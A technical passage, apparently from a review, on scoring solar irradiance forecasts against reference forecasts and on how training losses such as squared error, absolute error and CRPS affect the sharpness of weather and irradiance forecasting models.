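Let $A_f$ be the score of the forecast, $A_{ref}$ the score of the reference and $A_p$ the score of a perfect forecast. The general skill score is

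$$s = \frac{A_f - A_{ref}}{A_p - A_{ref}}$$

A perfect forecast has an RMSE of zero, so for RMSE this becomes

$$s = 1 - \frac{\text{RMSE}}{\text{RMSE}_{ref}}$$

A score of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means that the reference was better. If a desert forecast has an RMSE of 60 W/m² and its reference has 65 W/m², its skill is 8%. A coastal forecast with an RMSE of 110 W/m² and a reference of 160 W/m² would have a skill of 31%, despite having nearly twice the error of the desert forecast.

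In *Short-term forecasting of solar irradiance without local telemetry*, Lago, De Brabandere and colleagues (2018) forecast irradiance up to six hours ahead at 25 Dutch sites. They report skill scores because RMSE, even as a percentage of the mean, is hard to compare across locations, climates and seasons.

Models evaluated on the same test set share the same reference forecast, so ranking them by skill score gives the same order as ranking them by RMSE. The skill score therefore favors smooth forecasts just as RMSE does.

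Some researchers use MSE instead of RMSE in the skill score formula. The two versions are related by $s_{MSE} = 1 - (1-s)^2$, where $s$ is the RMSE version, so a forecast with an RMSE 20% lower than the reference's has an MSE 36% lower. Readers need to know which version a paper used to interpret its score.

### Climatology, persistence and their combination

Persistence forecasts that irradiance will stay at its last measured value. This works for a few minutes ahead, but a reading of 300 W/m² on a clear morning is a poor forecast for noon. Smart persistence holds the clear-sky index constant instead, so its forecast changes with the sun's position. Climatology forecasts a long-term average, which can be the average irradiance, the average for the month and hour, or the average clear-sky index multiplied by the clear-sky irradiance.

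Smart persistence works well when clouds change slowly, and climatology of the index works better once the current sky no longer gives much information about the future. A weighted average of the two can beat both. Let $k_t$ be the current index, $\bar{k}$ its average, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $\gamma$ its lagged autocorrelation, which is the correlation between the index and its own value $h$ steps later. The forecast is

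$$\hat{k}_{t+h} = w\,k_t + (1-w)\,\bar{k}$$

If the mean, the variance and the autocorrelation don't change over time, the expected squared error is

$$\text{MSE} = \sigma^2(1 + w^2 - 2w\gamma)$$

Setting $w=0$ gives climatology, with an RMSE of $\sigma$. Setting $w=1$ gives smart persistence, with an RMSE of $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\gamma)}$. The derivative is zero at $w=\gamma$, which gives the lowest possible value:

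$$\text{RMSE}_{ref} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$$

The optimal combination shrinks smart persistence towards its average, using the same rule that minimizes the RMSE of any imperfect forecast. The table gives the RMSE of each reference as a multiple of $\sigma$.

| Autocorrelation | Climatology | Smart persistence | Optimal combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
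| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

Smart persistence is worse than climatology once the autocorrelation falls below 0.5. The combination is never worse than either of them.

Voyant, Notton and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarks for Solar Radiation Time Series Forecasting*, tested these references on hourly data from Ajaccio in Corsica. They applied persistence to the clear-sky index, which makes it smart persistence, and gave errors as percentages of the mean irradiance:

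| Hours ahead | RMSE, smart persistence | RMSE, combination | MAE, smart persistence | MAE, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.1 | 21.3 | 11.9 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 40.2 | 30.5 | 21.7 | 20.7 |
| 6 | 55.0 | 34.0 | 29.3 | 23.1 |
| 10 | 49.3 | 34.8 | 29.2 | 23.9 |

Ten hours ahead, the RMSE of smart persistence is 1.42 times that of the combination, almost exactly the $\sqrt{2}$ that the formula gives for an autocorrelation of zero. At six hours the ratio is 1.62, which the formula gives only if the autocorrelation is negative. Errors in the clear-sky index when the sun is low are a likely cause, since smart persistence multiplies them by a much larger clear-sky value at midday.

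The theory also failed on the Greek island of Tilos, where Voyant and colleagues used 15-minute measurements of irradiance on a tilted surface. For forecasts one step ahead, the combination had an RMSE of 19.3%, against 13.5% for persistence. An optimal weight would have prevented this, but the usual weight $\gamma$ is optimal only if the statistics of the index are stable, and it minimizes the error in the index rather than in the irradiance.

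### Irradiance or the clear-sky index

The formula $\sigma\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ belongs to the clear-sky index. Applied directly to irradiance, it would treat the rise and fall of the sun as random variation. To get a reference forecast in W/m², the forecaster multiplies the index forecast by the clear-sky irradiance. If errors in the index were unrelated to the height of the sun, the result would be

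$$\text{MSE}_{ref} = \overline{G_{cs}^2}\;\sigma^2\,(1-\gamma^2)$$

The three factors describe how much sun the site gets, how much its clouds vary and how quickly they change. In practice the errors do depend on the sun's height, so researchers should compute the reference forecasts and their RMSE hour by hour instead of relying on the formula.

In 2013, before the combination became the recommended reference, Marquez and Coimbra proposed a skill measure based on the index:

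$$s = 1 - \frac{U}{V}, \qquad U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{f_i-y_i}{G_{cs,i}}\right)^2}, \qquad V = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(k_i-k_{i-h})^2}$$

$U$ measures the forecast's errors relative to the clear-sky irradiance, and $V$ measures how much the clear-sky index changes over the forecast's lead time. $V$ is also the RMSE of smart persistence for the index, so the score is an RMSE skill score on the index with smart persistence as the reference. As Lago and colleagues note, persistence always scores zero.

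The choice between irradiance and the index can reverse a ranking by skill, as it can for RMSE. Take again Model A, with index errors of 0.1 at a clear-sky irradiance of 900 W/m² and 0.3 at 300 W/m², and Model B, with an error of 0.2 in both hours. If smart persistence has an index error of 0.25 in both hours, the skill scores are:

| Model | Skill on irradiance | Skill on the index |
|---|---|---|
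| A | 46% | 11% |
| B | 20% | 20% |

Papers that report "skill over smart persistence" should therefore say which quantity they scored.

### The potential skill score

Mayer and Yang's potential skill score is the RMSE skill that a forecast would have after the best possible linear correction. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between forecasts and observations. Removing the bias and shrinking the forecasts' swings by the right amount lowers the RMSE to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Dividing by the RMSE of the optimal combination cancels $\sigma$ and gives

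$$s_{pot} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{1-\gamma^2}}$$

For example, if $\rho = 0.90$ and $\gamma = 0.75$, the ratio under the root is 0.19/0.4375 = 0.434, and the potential skill is 1 − 0.659 = 0.34. The MSE version leaves out the root and gives 0.57 for the same forecast, so a table should not mix the two. The potential skill is positive only if the forecasts correlate more strongly with the observations than the observations do with their own past values.

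Mayer and Yang argued in their earlier paper on calibration that correlation is the best measure of what a weather forecast could achieve, because linear corrections don't change it. The potential skill score converts that correlation to the usual skill scale.

They tested it on the 32,400 versions of a PV model described earlier, which are called model chains because each calculates the light on the panels, their temperature and the inverter's losses in turn. Every chain used the same weather forecasts, so the differences came only from the equations. When Mayer and Yang plotted MAE against RMSE, the best chains formed a trade-off curve, along which any reduction in RMSE came with a higher MAE. The ends of the curve had these skill scores:

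| Chain | Actual RMSE skill | Potential RMSE skill |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest RMSE | 36.13% | 36.42% |
| Lowest MAE | 33.65% | 36.07% |

The chain with the lowest MAE had an RMSE about 4% higher than the chain with the lowest RMSE. Its actual skill was 2.48 percentage points lower, but its potential skill was only 0.35 points lower. Most of the gap in skill therefore came from differences in bias and spread that a linear correction could remove. One would expect this from chains that all received the same weather information.

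A serious weakness of potential skill is that it can be high for a badly biased forecast. Suppose the index has a standard deviation of 0.3, and a forecast with $\rho = 0.90$ has the right spread for the lowest RMSE but is always 0.2 too high. Its RMSE is 0.24, while the optimal combination used as the reference has an RMSE of 0.20 if $\gamma = 0.75$. The actual skill is therefore −20%, but the potential skill is 34%. An operator would do better with the reference than with the uncorrected forecast. Potential skill also assumes a correction fitted to the test data, whereas a real correction has to be fitted to past data, and the bias may have changed since then. Reporting actual and potential skill together solves much of this problem, because the gap between them shows how much the forecast loses through bias and wrong spread.

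Both correlations must also come from the same series. Suppose that on the day from the previous section, with hourly clear-sky values from 100 to 900 W/m², the index varies independently of the hour with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.3. A forecast that always gives 70% of the clear-sky irradiance contains no information about clouds, but its correlation with the measured irradiance is 0.74 because both follow the sun. Combining that 0.74 with an index autocorrelation of 0.75 gives a potential skill of −2%, as though the forecast were nearly as good as the optimal combination. The forecast's correlation with the observed index is effectively zero, so the correct skill is −51%.

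### How the choice of reference changes the score

The easiest way to raise a skill score is to choose a weaker reference. Nguyen and Müsgens (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Solar Forecasting Based on Skill Score*, collected 4,687 RMSE skill scores from 188 papers. They had to leave out another 96 papers that used a different error measure or a different reference. Their regression estimates how much higher skill is against a weaker reference than against a combination of smart persistence and climatology, after allowing for differences in lead time, climate, inputs and model type:

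| Lead time | Against persistence | Against smart persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 hour | +16 points | +11 points |
| 1 to 6 hours | +52 points | +27 points |
| More than 6 hours | +11 points | +9 points |

The regressions explain only 21% to 51% of the variation in skill, so the estimates are rough, but the results from Ajaccio suggest that they are realistic. A forecaster there who submitted the optimal combination as a new model would report a skill against smart persistence of 4% at one hour, 24% at three hours and 38% at six hours, although the skill against the combination itself would be zero.

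The names of the references are not settled. *Intra-day solar irradiation forecast using RLS filters and satellite images* (2020) notes that some authors use "smart persistence" for keeping the current index and others for averaging the last $h$ values of the index when forecasting $h$ steps ahead. Averaging more values moves the forecast towards climatology. Nguyen and Müsgens combine smart persistence with a climatology that they define as the average of the whole sample, which is a constant that ignores the time of day. Their combination is probably a weaker reference than one that averages the index.

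For day-ahead smart persistence, Khan and colleagues use the index from 48 hours earlier. This is sensible because a forecast for tomorrow afternoon often has to be ready before this afternoon's measurements exist. Using the index from 24 hours earlier would then give the reference information the forecaster didn't have and make the skill look too low. Khan and colleagues also suggest a physical model chain as a stronger reference. This is a tougher test for a machine-learning model that already uses weather forecasts, because beating smart persistence a day ahead may only show that the weather forecasts are useful.

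The optimal combination is a good reference for RMSE but not necessarily for MAE. *Analysis of persistence-based solar irradiance forecasting benchmarks* (Alonso-Suárez, Aicardi and Marchesoni-Acland, 2022) compared references at four sites in the Pampa Húmeda region of South America. On hourly data, the combination had the lowest RMSE of the simple references at every lead time and almost matched a regression on the last five measurements. For MAE, keeping the current index was competitive up to about three hours ahead. The Ajaccio results show the same pattern, with smart persistence having the lower MAE one hour ahead.

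Smart persistence can have a lower MAE than its combination with the average because clear skies often stay clear. If the current clear-sky index is 1, the average is 0.7 and the autocorrelation is 0.75, the combination forecasts 0.925. On a cloudless day this is 7.5% too low every hour, whereas smart persistence is exactly right. Smart persistence occasionally has large errors when clouds arrive, but these count for more in RMSE than in MAE. A study that reports an MAE skill score should therefore use the reference with the lowest MAE.

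Voyant and colleagues would let forecasters test several simple references and use the best one for their site. In Nancy, exponential smoothing, an average that gives progressively less weight to older measurements, did best on an error measure based on MAE. At most of their other sites, an average of several simple methods did best. Choosing the best reference makes skill scores harder to inflate, but it makes scores from different sites less comparable, although the reference was meant to allow such comparisons. Alonso-Suárez and colleagues describe the same trade-off and prefer to keep the combination because it is simple and already recommended. That seems right for published comparisons, and researchers can add the stronger reference as another row in the table.

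Even with a common reference, skill scores aren't comparable across all sites and lead times. In the regression, forecasts up to an hour ahead had about 8 points more skill in snowy climates than in mild temperate ones, and about 20 points less in polar climates. Nguyen and Müsgens suggest that difficult weather makes the gap between a good model and a simple reference more visible. Skill also rises with lead time up to about six hours, because the reference loses accuracy faster than the model does. A model's skill can therefore rise from 10% at ten minutes to 30% at two hours while its error grows.

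The same formula works for CRPS, but the choice of reference matters even more. Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul report a CRPS skill of 0.34 over smart persistence for their probabilistic model. Smart persistence gives a single number, so its CRPS equals its MAE. In the earlier example of an hour with a 70% chance of sun, a forecast of the correct probabilities has an expected CRPS of 118 W/m², and the best single number has 168 W/m². The first forecast has a skill of 30% over the second, although both forecasters had the same information.

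This may partly explain why SUNSET, a neural network that gives single-number forecasts, had a worse CRPS skill than Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul's model despite a lower RMSE (97.6 against 104.1 W/m²). SUNSET also had access to measured irradiance, which their model didn't. A probabilistic reference, such as the spread of past errors around smart persistence, would show more clearly how much information about the clouds their model captures.

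### Sensitivity to the clear-sky model

Smart persistence and the combination both need a clear-sky model, so a poor model could weaken the reference and inflate the skill score. *NICEk Metrics* (2025) lists this dependence among the faults of skill scores and proposes a different family of measures. *Symmetry-Constrained Forecasting of Periodically Correlated Energy Processes* (2026) warns that the references can become less accurate when clear-sky data are missing or inconsistent. In its tests, a simple neural network that used no clear-sky model had lower errors than either reference.

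The choice between good clear-sky models seems to matter little. Yang's *Choice of clear-sky model in solar forecasting* (2020) compared three models of increasing complexity, Ineichen-Perez, McClear and REST2. AIP's *When it comes to forecasting solar irradiance* (2020) reports that the forecasts had similar RMSEs with all three. Yang therefore recommended McClear, which is easy to obtain for any location.

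A short calculation shows why a more accurate clear-sky model may not help. Smart persistence forecasts

$$\hat{G}_{t+h} = G_t\,\frac{G_{cs,t+h}}{G_{cs,t}}$$

Clear-sky persistence depends on the clear-sky model only through the ratio of two clear-sky values, so the error cancels if the model always runs 10% too high. It also cancels in climatology and in the combination of the two forecasts, because the average clear-sky index becomes smaller by the same factor.

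A timing error doesn't cancel. Suppose the true clear-sky irradiance rises steadily from 300 W/m² at 8:00 to 500 W/m² at 9:00, but the model's clock is 15 minutes late and gives 250 and 450 W/m². On a cloudless morning, smart persistence would forecast 300 × 450/250 = 540 W/m² for 9:00, which is 40 W/m² too high. With the correct clock, the error would be zero. *On the Importance of Clearsky Model in Short-Term Solar Radiation Forecasting* lists such mismatches between measurements and clear-sky values among the main problems, especially at low sun. Researchers can check for them by plotting both for a few cloudless days.

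The same study points out that the atmospheric data McClear needs arrive two days late, so operators can't use McClear in real time. A reference computed with it afterwards contains information about haze that no one had when the forecast was due. This probably has little effect on forecasts a few hours ahead, since much of the error from haze cancels in the ratio.

Yang also found that even the best clear-sky models don't make the index stationary. Its statistics still change slowly over time with the clear-sky irradiance, so a single value of $\gamma$ for all hours is only an approximation. This is a better reason for caution than the choice of clear-sky model, because it affects the optimal combination and the potential skill score whichever model a researcher uses.

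### Averaging skill scores

Researchers who test a model on many days or lead times can pool all the errors and compute one skill score, or compute many skill scores and average them. The results can differ in sign. Suppose a model faces one cloudy day and one clear day with equal numbers of hours:

| | Model RMSE (W/m²) | Smart persistence RMSE (W/m²) | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy day | 90 | 120 | 25% |
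| Clear day | 10 | 5 | −100% |
| Average of the two skill scores | – | – | −38% |
| Errors pooled over both days | 64 | 85 | 25% |

Smart persistence is almost perfect on a clear day, so an error of only 10 W/m² gives a model a very negative skill score and pulls down its average skill. In *Deep Learning Multi-Horizon Irradiance Nowcasting*, which tested its models on seven days in Norway, the models had low RMSEs but mostly negative skill on calm days.

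Pooling has the opposite fault, because the cloudy days produce nearly all of the squared error. If the model's RMSE on the clear day were 30 W/m² instead of 10, the pooled skill would fall only from 25% to 21%. Pooled skill is still the better headline number because it avoids dividing by a reference error close to zero. Skill by day or by type of sky can then show where the model has a higher RMSE than the reference.

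Papers also differ in how they combine lead times. *FarSky* computes its scores separately for each minute up to 30 minutes ahead and then averages them, while Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul pool the errors from all eight of their lead times before taking the ratio. Their CRPS skill rose from 0.03 at the first lead time, two minutes ahead, to about 0.4 at the later ones, and the pooled value was 0.34. Pooling gives the early lead times little weight because both the model and smart persistence make small errors there.

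## Experiments that changed the training loss

Published models differ in design, data and training time as well as in their loss, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of squared error. Garg and colleagues, for example, ran ten AI weather models and found that every design trained on squared error lost energy in its small-scale features. This agrees with the theory, but those designs may have something else in common that explains the result. A cleaner test is to train the same network on the same data with different losses.

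### Two losses for forecasts from sky images

Paletta, Arbod and Lasenby (2021), in *Benchmarking of Deep Learning Irradiance Forecasting Models from Sky Images*, ran this test on forecasts of irradiance ten minutes ahead at a research station near Paris. A camera photographed the whole sky every two minutes, and each network received eight minutes of images along with the measured irradiance and the sun's position. They trained the networks on 35,000 samples from 2017 and ran the final test on 10,000 samples from 2019.

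Paletta and colleagues trained four networks, each once on absolute error and once on squared error. The plain convolutional network (CNN) detects patterns in images but, unlike the LSTM, 3D-CNN and ConvLSTM, has no special mechanism for following changes over time. The skill scores in the table are relative to smart persistence, and the text below explains the last three columns.

| Network | Training loss | RMSE skill (%) | MAE skill (%) | Ramp score (W/m² per minute) | Time distortion index (%) | Time distortion mix |
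|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart persistence | – | 0 | 0 | 28.9 | 7.8 | 0.79 |
| CNN | absolute | 18.1 | 6.7 | 20.7 | 9.4 | 0.48 |
| CNN | squared | 18.1 | −3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 | 0.34 |
| LSTM | absolute | 17.6 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 9.4 | 0.49 |
| LSTM | squared | 19.2 | 3.1 | 20.2 | 10.0 | 0.34 |
| 3D-CNN | absolute | 17.9 | 10.4 | 21.6 | 9.1 | 0.61 |
| 3D-CNN | squared | 19.7 | 5.8 | 19.6 | 9.4 | 0.49 |
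| ConvLSTM | absolute | 18.7 | 9.4 | 20.9 | 8.9 | 0.59 |
| ConvLSTM | squared | 20.4 | 6.2 | 20.2 | 9.8 | 0.64 |

Across the four networks, changing from absolute to squared error raised the RMSE skill by an average of 1.3 points and lowered the MAE skill by an average of 6.3 points. The CNN's MAE skill fell the most, from 6.7% to −3.7%, which means that its average error grew by 11% and became larger than that of smart persistence. Its RMSE skill was 18.1% under both losses, so RMSE alone would not show any difference between the two versions.

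In theory, the CNN trained on squared error should have had the lower RMSE. The tie probably happened because the training set was small, since it disappeared when Paletta and colleagues added a second year of data. Squared error then gave the higher RMSE skill for all four networks. The CNN's skill, for example, was 22.2% with squared error and 20.2% with the other loss. The extra year also raised the average RMSE skill by more than two percentage points under either loss, so it helped more than changing the loss did.

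Forecasters often choose squared error to avoid large misses, but here it helped only a little. When the models were trained on absolute error, 5% of the forecasts missed by more than about 280 W/m², compared with about 274 W/m² for squared error. Training on squared error also made the forecasts flatter. The CNN, LSTM and 3D-CNN trained this way never forecast more than 900 W/m², although the irradiance sometimes rose above 1,000 W/m².

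### Ramps and delays

Paletta and colleagues also tested whether the networks could anticipate a cloud covering the sun. They used a ramp score, which is the average absolute difference between the slopes of the forecast and the observations, so lower is better. To get the slopes, an algorithm replaces each series with straight segments, starting a new one whenever a point leaves a narrow band around the current trend. The width of the band depends on the day's highest clear-sky irradiance.

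The ramp score also penalizes a mistimed ramp twice. Suppose the irradiance falls by 400 W/m² in four minutes and is constant for the rest of a 20-minute window. A flat forecast is wrong by 100 W/m² per minute for four minutes, which gives a ramp score of 20. A forecast with exactly the right drop, ten minutes late, is wrong by the same amount for eight minutes and scores 40. The ramp score can therefore improve when a forecast becomes flatter. In the table, every network has a better ramp score when trained with squared error, even though its forecasts vary less, so these scores are not good evidence that a network anticipates ramps. Nie and colleagues instead measure the share of observed ramps that a model forecasts.

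The time distortion index measures delays more directly. An algorithm stretches and compresses the time axis of the forecast until it matches the observations as closely as possible. The index is the amount of distortion this takes, as a percentage of the largest possible amount. The time distortion mix then shows the direction:

$$\text{mix} = 2\,\frac{\text{late distortion}}{\text{total distortion}} - 1$$

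The mix is +1 if the forecast is always late and −1 if it is always early. All the networks have a lower mix than smart persistence, but they seem to have been about as late. The formula gives a late distortion of about 7.8 × 0.895 = 7.0% for smart persistence and about 10.5 × 0.67 = 7.0% for the CNN trained on squared error. The other networks range from 6.7% to 8.0%. These figures are approximate because they combine published averages, but they suggest that the networks had a lower mix mainly because they were early more often.

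Paletta and colleagues concluded that the networks behaved like a "very smart persistence model". On one morning, all four predicted a peak ten minutes late, as smart persistence did. Under scattered clouds, smart persistence was sometimes high when the real irradiance was low, and the networks avoided the largest of these errors by forecasting values in between. The combination of smart persistence and climatology described earlier does much the same with a single weight and no camera.

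The networks trained on absolute error were late too, so squared error doesn't explain the delay. It may have more to do with how little the networks learned about moving clouds. A follow-up, *ECLIPSE* (Paletta, Hu and colleagues, 2021), kept squared error for the irradiance but also trained a network to predict future sky images, with each pixel given a label such as sky, cloud or sun. The new network was less late and anticipated some sudden changes, but its design was different too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra task.

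### Retraining GraphCast

Global weather models offer a larger test of the same theory. GraphCast, a model from Google DeepMind, predicts the weather six hours ahead and then uses its own output to predict the next six hours. Training on squared error makes it blur small features, because a blurred feature has a lower squared error than a sharp one in the wrong place. Subich and colleagues changed the loss to remove this advantage of blurring.

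They start from the same identity as the earlier split for a time series, applied to waves of one length on the map. Let $a_f$ and $a_y$ be the amplitudes of the forecast and the observed waves, and $r$ their correlation. The squared error at that wavelength is

$$(a_f-a_y)^2 + 2\,a_f a_y\,(1-r)$$

The amplitude part, $(a_f-a_y)^2$, penalizes features of the wrong strength, and the decorrelation part, $2a_fa_y(1-r)$, penalizes misplaced ones. A model can reduce the decorrelation part by weakening its features, because $a_f$ appears there too. Subich and colleagues replaced $a_f a_y$ with the larger of the two squared amplitudes:

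$$(a_f-a_y)^2 + 2\max(a_f^2, a_y^2)\,(1-r)$$

Suppose the true amplitude is 1 and the correlation is 0.6. Ordinary squared error is 0.80 for a forecast with the full amplitude and 0.64 for one with 60% of it, so blurring reduces the error. Under the adjusted loss, the full-amplitude forecast still scores 0.80, but the weaker one scores 0.96. The adjusted loss is lowest at the true amplitude, and the model can reduce the decorrelation part only by placing its features better.

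Subich and colleagues trained the published version of GraphCast further with this loss. The extra training took about 26 days on a single graphics processor, compared with roughly a year to train a similar model from scratch. They tested the result on the weather of 2022 and report that its effective resolution, the shortest wavelength at which the model still behaves realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km.

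The two figures come from different criteria. The original model's five-day forecasts lose more than a quarter of the real energy at wavelengths below about 1,250 km. The retrained model never loses that much, but it has too much energy below about 160 km, which is also a fault. Subich and colleagues say that anyone who mentions effective resolution should ask "effective at what?", and the 160 km figure doesn't mean that the model can predict where a feature of that size will be.

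The original GraphCast forecast tropical cyclones that were too weak, especially at longer lead times. The retrained model forecast them to be about as strong as in the weather analysis used as the truth. Both models had the same errors in the storms' positions, because the large-scale winds that steer cyclones were already well forecast. The retrained model also forecast strong winds at weather stations more realistically, but the range of temperatures hardly changed.

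### Realistic amplitude without more information

Features can have the right strength without being in the right places. Take the forecast above with a correlation of 0.6 and 60% of the true amplitude, which is the amplitude that minimizes MSE at that correlation. Multiplying all its features by 1/0.6 gives it the full amplitude, leaves the correlation at 0.6 and raises the MSE from 0.64 to 0.80. Reaching the full amplitude by adding random features unrelated to the weather lowers the correlation to 0.36 and doubles the MSE to 1.28. Both forecasts then have the correct amplitude, so a plot of energy by wavelength can't distinguish them. Even the rescaled forecast contains no information that the blurred one lacked, since anyone who knew the correlation could do the multiplication afterwards.

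To test whether the retrained model gave better forecasts overall, Subich and colleagues grouped nine forecasts of the same moment, started 12 hours apart, and computed the CRPS of the group as a predictive distribution. They also gave GraphCast the same amount of extra training with ordinary squared error and with absolute error, so that extra training couldn't explain the results. The table shows the CRPS five days ahead.

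| Quantity | Squared error | Absolute error | Adjusted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure pattern about 5 km up (m²/s²) | 82.1 | 80.6 | 80.5 |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up (K) | 0.664 | 0.654 | 0.653 |
| Humidity about 3 km up (g/kg) | 0.526 | 0.499 | 0.510 |
| East–west wind about 1.5 km up (m/s) | 1.335 | 1.313 | 1.341 |

Across these four quantities and three lead times, absolute error gave the best CRPS in eight of twelve comparisons, the adjusted loss in four, and ordinary squared error in none. The model trained on absolute error still blurred small features, though slightly less than the one trained on squared error, so a good CRPS did not require a sharp forecast. But this CRPS is computed separately at each grid point, so forecasting a realistic storm improves it only a little. A forecaster who needs the strength of a cyclone would still prefer the adjusted loss.

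Rain was an exception to the improvements. With the adjusted loss, GraphCast's rain forecasts got worse at short lead times and only slightly better at long ones. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is patchy and never negative, so a sum of waves describes it poorly. Irradiance under broken cloud is also patchy and bounded. GraphCast doesn't forecast solar radiation, so the experiment can't show whether the loss would improve irradiance forecasts, but the rain result is a reason for caution.

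### The cost in RMSE

Restoring the true amplitude raises the RMSE. For an unbiased forecast with correlation $r$, the formulas given earlier imply that the RMSE is then the lowest possible RMSE multiplied by

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+r}}$$

The cost is 2.6% when the correlation is 0.9, 12% when it is 0.6 and 41% when it is zero.

Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues (2025), in *FastNet*, trained a global weather model from the UK's Met Office and the Alan Turing Institute on squared error, then trained it further with a version of Subich and colleagues' loss. The further training raised the RMSE by only a few percent, and the model kept much more of the energy in its smaller features. The increase was small because large weather systems, which are easier to predict, account for most of the variation in these maps. Irradiance ten minutes ahead under broken cloud is harder to predict, so the same change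 would probably raise the RMSE more.

Unlike Subich and colleagues, Dunstan and colleagues compared the new version with a model that had received less training. The RMSE comparison still seems valid, because extra training would normally lower RMSE. The new loss didn't remove a fault that comes from the network's design, which is too much energy at a wavelength of about two degrees, the spacing of the mesh on which the network does its calculations.

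Dunstan and colleagues removed most of it by adding errors in the slopes of the weather fields to the loss. This also raised the RMSE, and at long lead times the model put Storm Ciarán, which hit north-western Europe in November 2023, too far west. A model that combined all their changes had an RMSE very similar to that of the model trained on squared error. They describe their settings as a proof of principle, so a better balance may exist.

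They also found that training on squared error makes forecast winds too weak when the wind's direction is uncertain. Weather models usually store wind as an eastward and a northward speed. Suppose the wind will blow at 10 m/s but is equally likely to come from the north-west or the south-west. The mean eastward speed is 7.1 m/s and the mean northward speed is zero, so the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a wind of 7.1 m/s. When Dunstan and colleagues added wind speed to the loss as a separate quantity, the forecast speeds became more realistic, although the strongest winds were still too weak.

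In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models*, a newer study from the same institutions, Chappell, Arana and colleagues (2026) looked at much smaller features. They trained a model with a 1.5 km grid over the UK with each of three losses: ordinary squared error, an adjusted loss based on waves that span the whole map, and a similar loss based on wavelets, which are short waves confined to a small area. The wavelet loss therefore depends more on where each feature is.

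At weather stations, the model trained on squared error generally had a slightly lower RMSE than the wavelet version, especially for rain. The wavelet version did better on a score that allows for small errors in position. This score treats the grid points around a station, in squares from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11 points, as a set of possible forecasts and computes their CRPS. A blurred forecast has nearly the same value at all these points, so it is scored almost like a single forecast. A sharper one gets credit for its local variation, even if it puts features slightly in the wrong place. Chappell and colleagues warn that a smaller local bias or more realistic intensities could also improve the score. The wavelet version also forecast heavy rain better, but all three versions underestimated the heaviest rain.

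### Training on CRPS

All the models so far give one forecast per case, which is either blurred, or sharp but often misplaced. A model can avoid this tradeoff by giving several forecasts. One way to train such a model is to supply random numbers along with the weather data, so that each run gives a different result, and to use CRPS as the loss. If the model makes two forecasts for each case, the loss is their average absolute error minus half the absolute difference between them.

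In the hour that is equally likely to bring 300 or 900 W/m², two forecasts of 600 W/m² have an average error of 300 and are identical, so the loss is 300. If the model instead picks 300 or 900 at random for each forecast, the average error is still 300, but the two forecasts differ by 300 on average. The loss is then 150, the same as the CRPS of the correct probabilities. The model therefore gets a lower loss by forecasting both outcomes than by forecasting their average.

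With two forecasts, this loss is zero whenever one of them is exactly right, however wrong the other is. If the observation is 900 W/m² and the forecasts are 900 and 0, the average error is 450, but the loss then subtracts half the difference between the forecasts, which is also 450. Lang, Leutbecher and Hatfield (2026), in *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models*, therefore mixed in a small share of the standard CRPS formula, which subtracts less for the difference and so penalizes the wrong forecast.

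A more serious problem is that CRPS is calculated separately for each place. Suppose two neighbouring solar plants are always under the same cloud, so both get 300 W/m² or both get 900, with equal probability. A model that picks the value for each plant independently would have the best possible expected CRPS at both, but half of its forecasts would show one plant in sunshine and the other under cloud, which never happens. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a global model from NVIDIA and partners, adds a second CRPS calculated on the waves that make up the map, because individual forecasts can otherwise become implausible without any change in the score.

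Lang and colleagues trained twelve versions of a small global model on the same data with different losses. Plain CRPS did not control small-scale variation well, and neither did a score that treats the whole map as a single vector. Losses that score large and small features separately gave more realistic fields. But the weights on each scale and quantity, which they had chosen only roughly, mattered at least as much as the type of loss. In a separate test with larger models, three losses led to similar forecast skill, with some differences in the tropics. They note that larger models, finer grids or longer training could change the results.

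*Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) describes a similar comparison for a model that simulates the climate over long periods. The version trained only on CRPS produced daily rain with too much small-scale variation, the opposite of the blurring that squared error causes. Adding a score for the waves with a 10% weight removed the excess. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) reports a more realistic spectrum after adding a CRPS of the waves' energy.

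Diffusion models can produce sharp forecasts even when trained with squared error. In training, random noise is added to real weather maps, and the network learns to remove it. Subich and colleagues note that most diffusion weather models use squared error for this step. To make a forecast, the model starts from pure noise and removes it gradually. The network learns the average correction for each noisy map, but different starting noise leads to different sharp maps. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, trained one network design with diffusion, with a related method that also minimizes a squared error, and with CRPS. All three gave highly competitive forecasts. Blurring therefore comes from using squared error to train a single forecast of an uncertain outcome.

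Suwandee and Suwanwimolkul used a diffusion model to forecast solar irradiance from sky images. In one case where the irradiance rose by 700 W/m², the models that give a single number predicted only part of the rise, while the range of the diffusion model's forecasts contained most of it. On 334 samples with ramps, its CRPS skill over smart persistence was 0.44, against 0.34 for a variant of the same model and 0.31 or less for the other methods. A high skill on ramp samples alone doesn't prove that a model anticipates ramps. Smart persistence fails whenever the irradiance changes suddenly, so it is a weak reference for these samples. Choosing the samples by what happened also favours models that forecast large changes too often, because their false alarms on calm days don't count.

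## Benchmarks that measure more than average error

An RMSE of 100 W/m² can come from many small errors or from a few sudden changes (ramps) that the forecast missed. Researchers have tried to separate these cases by sorting errors by weather, counting the ramps that a forecast predicted, scoring whole distributions and allowing for small errors in position.

### The joint distribution of forecasts and observations

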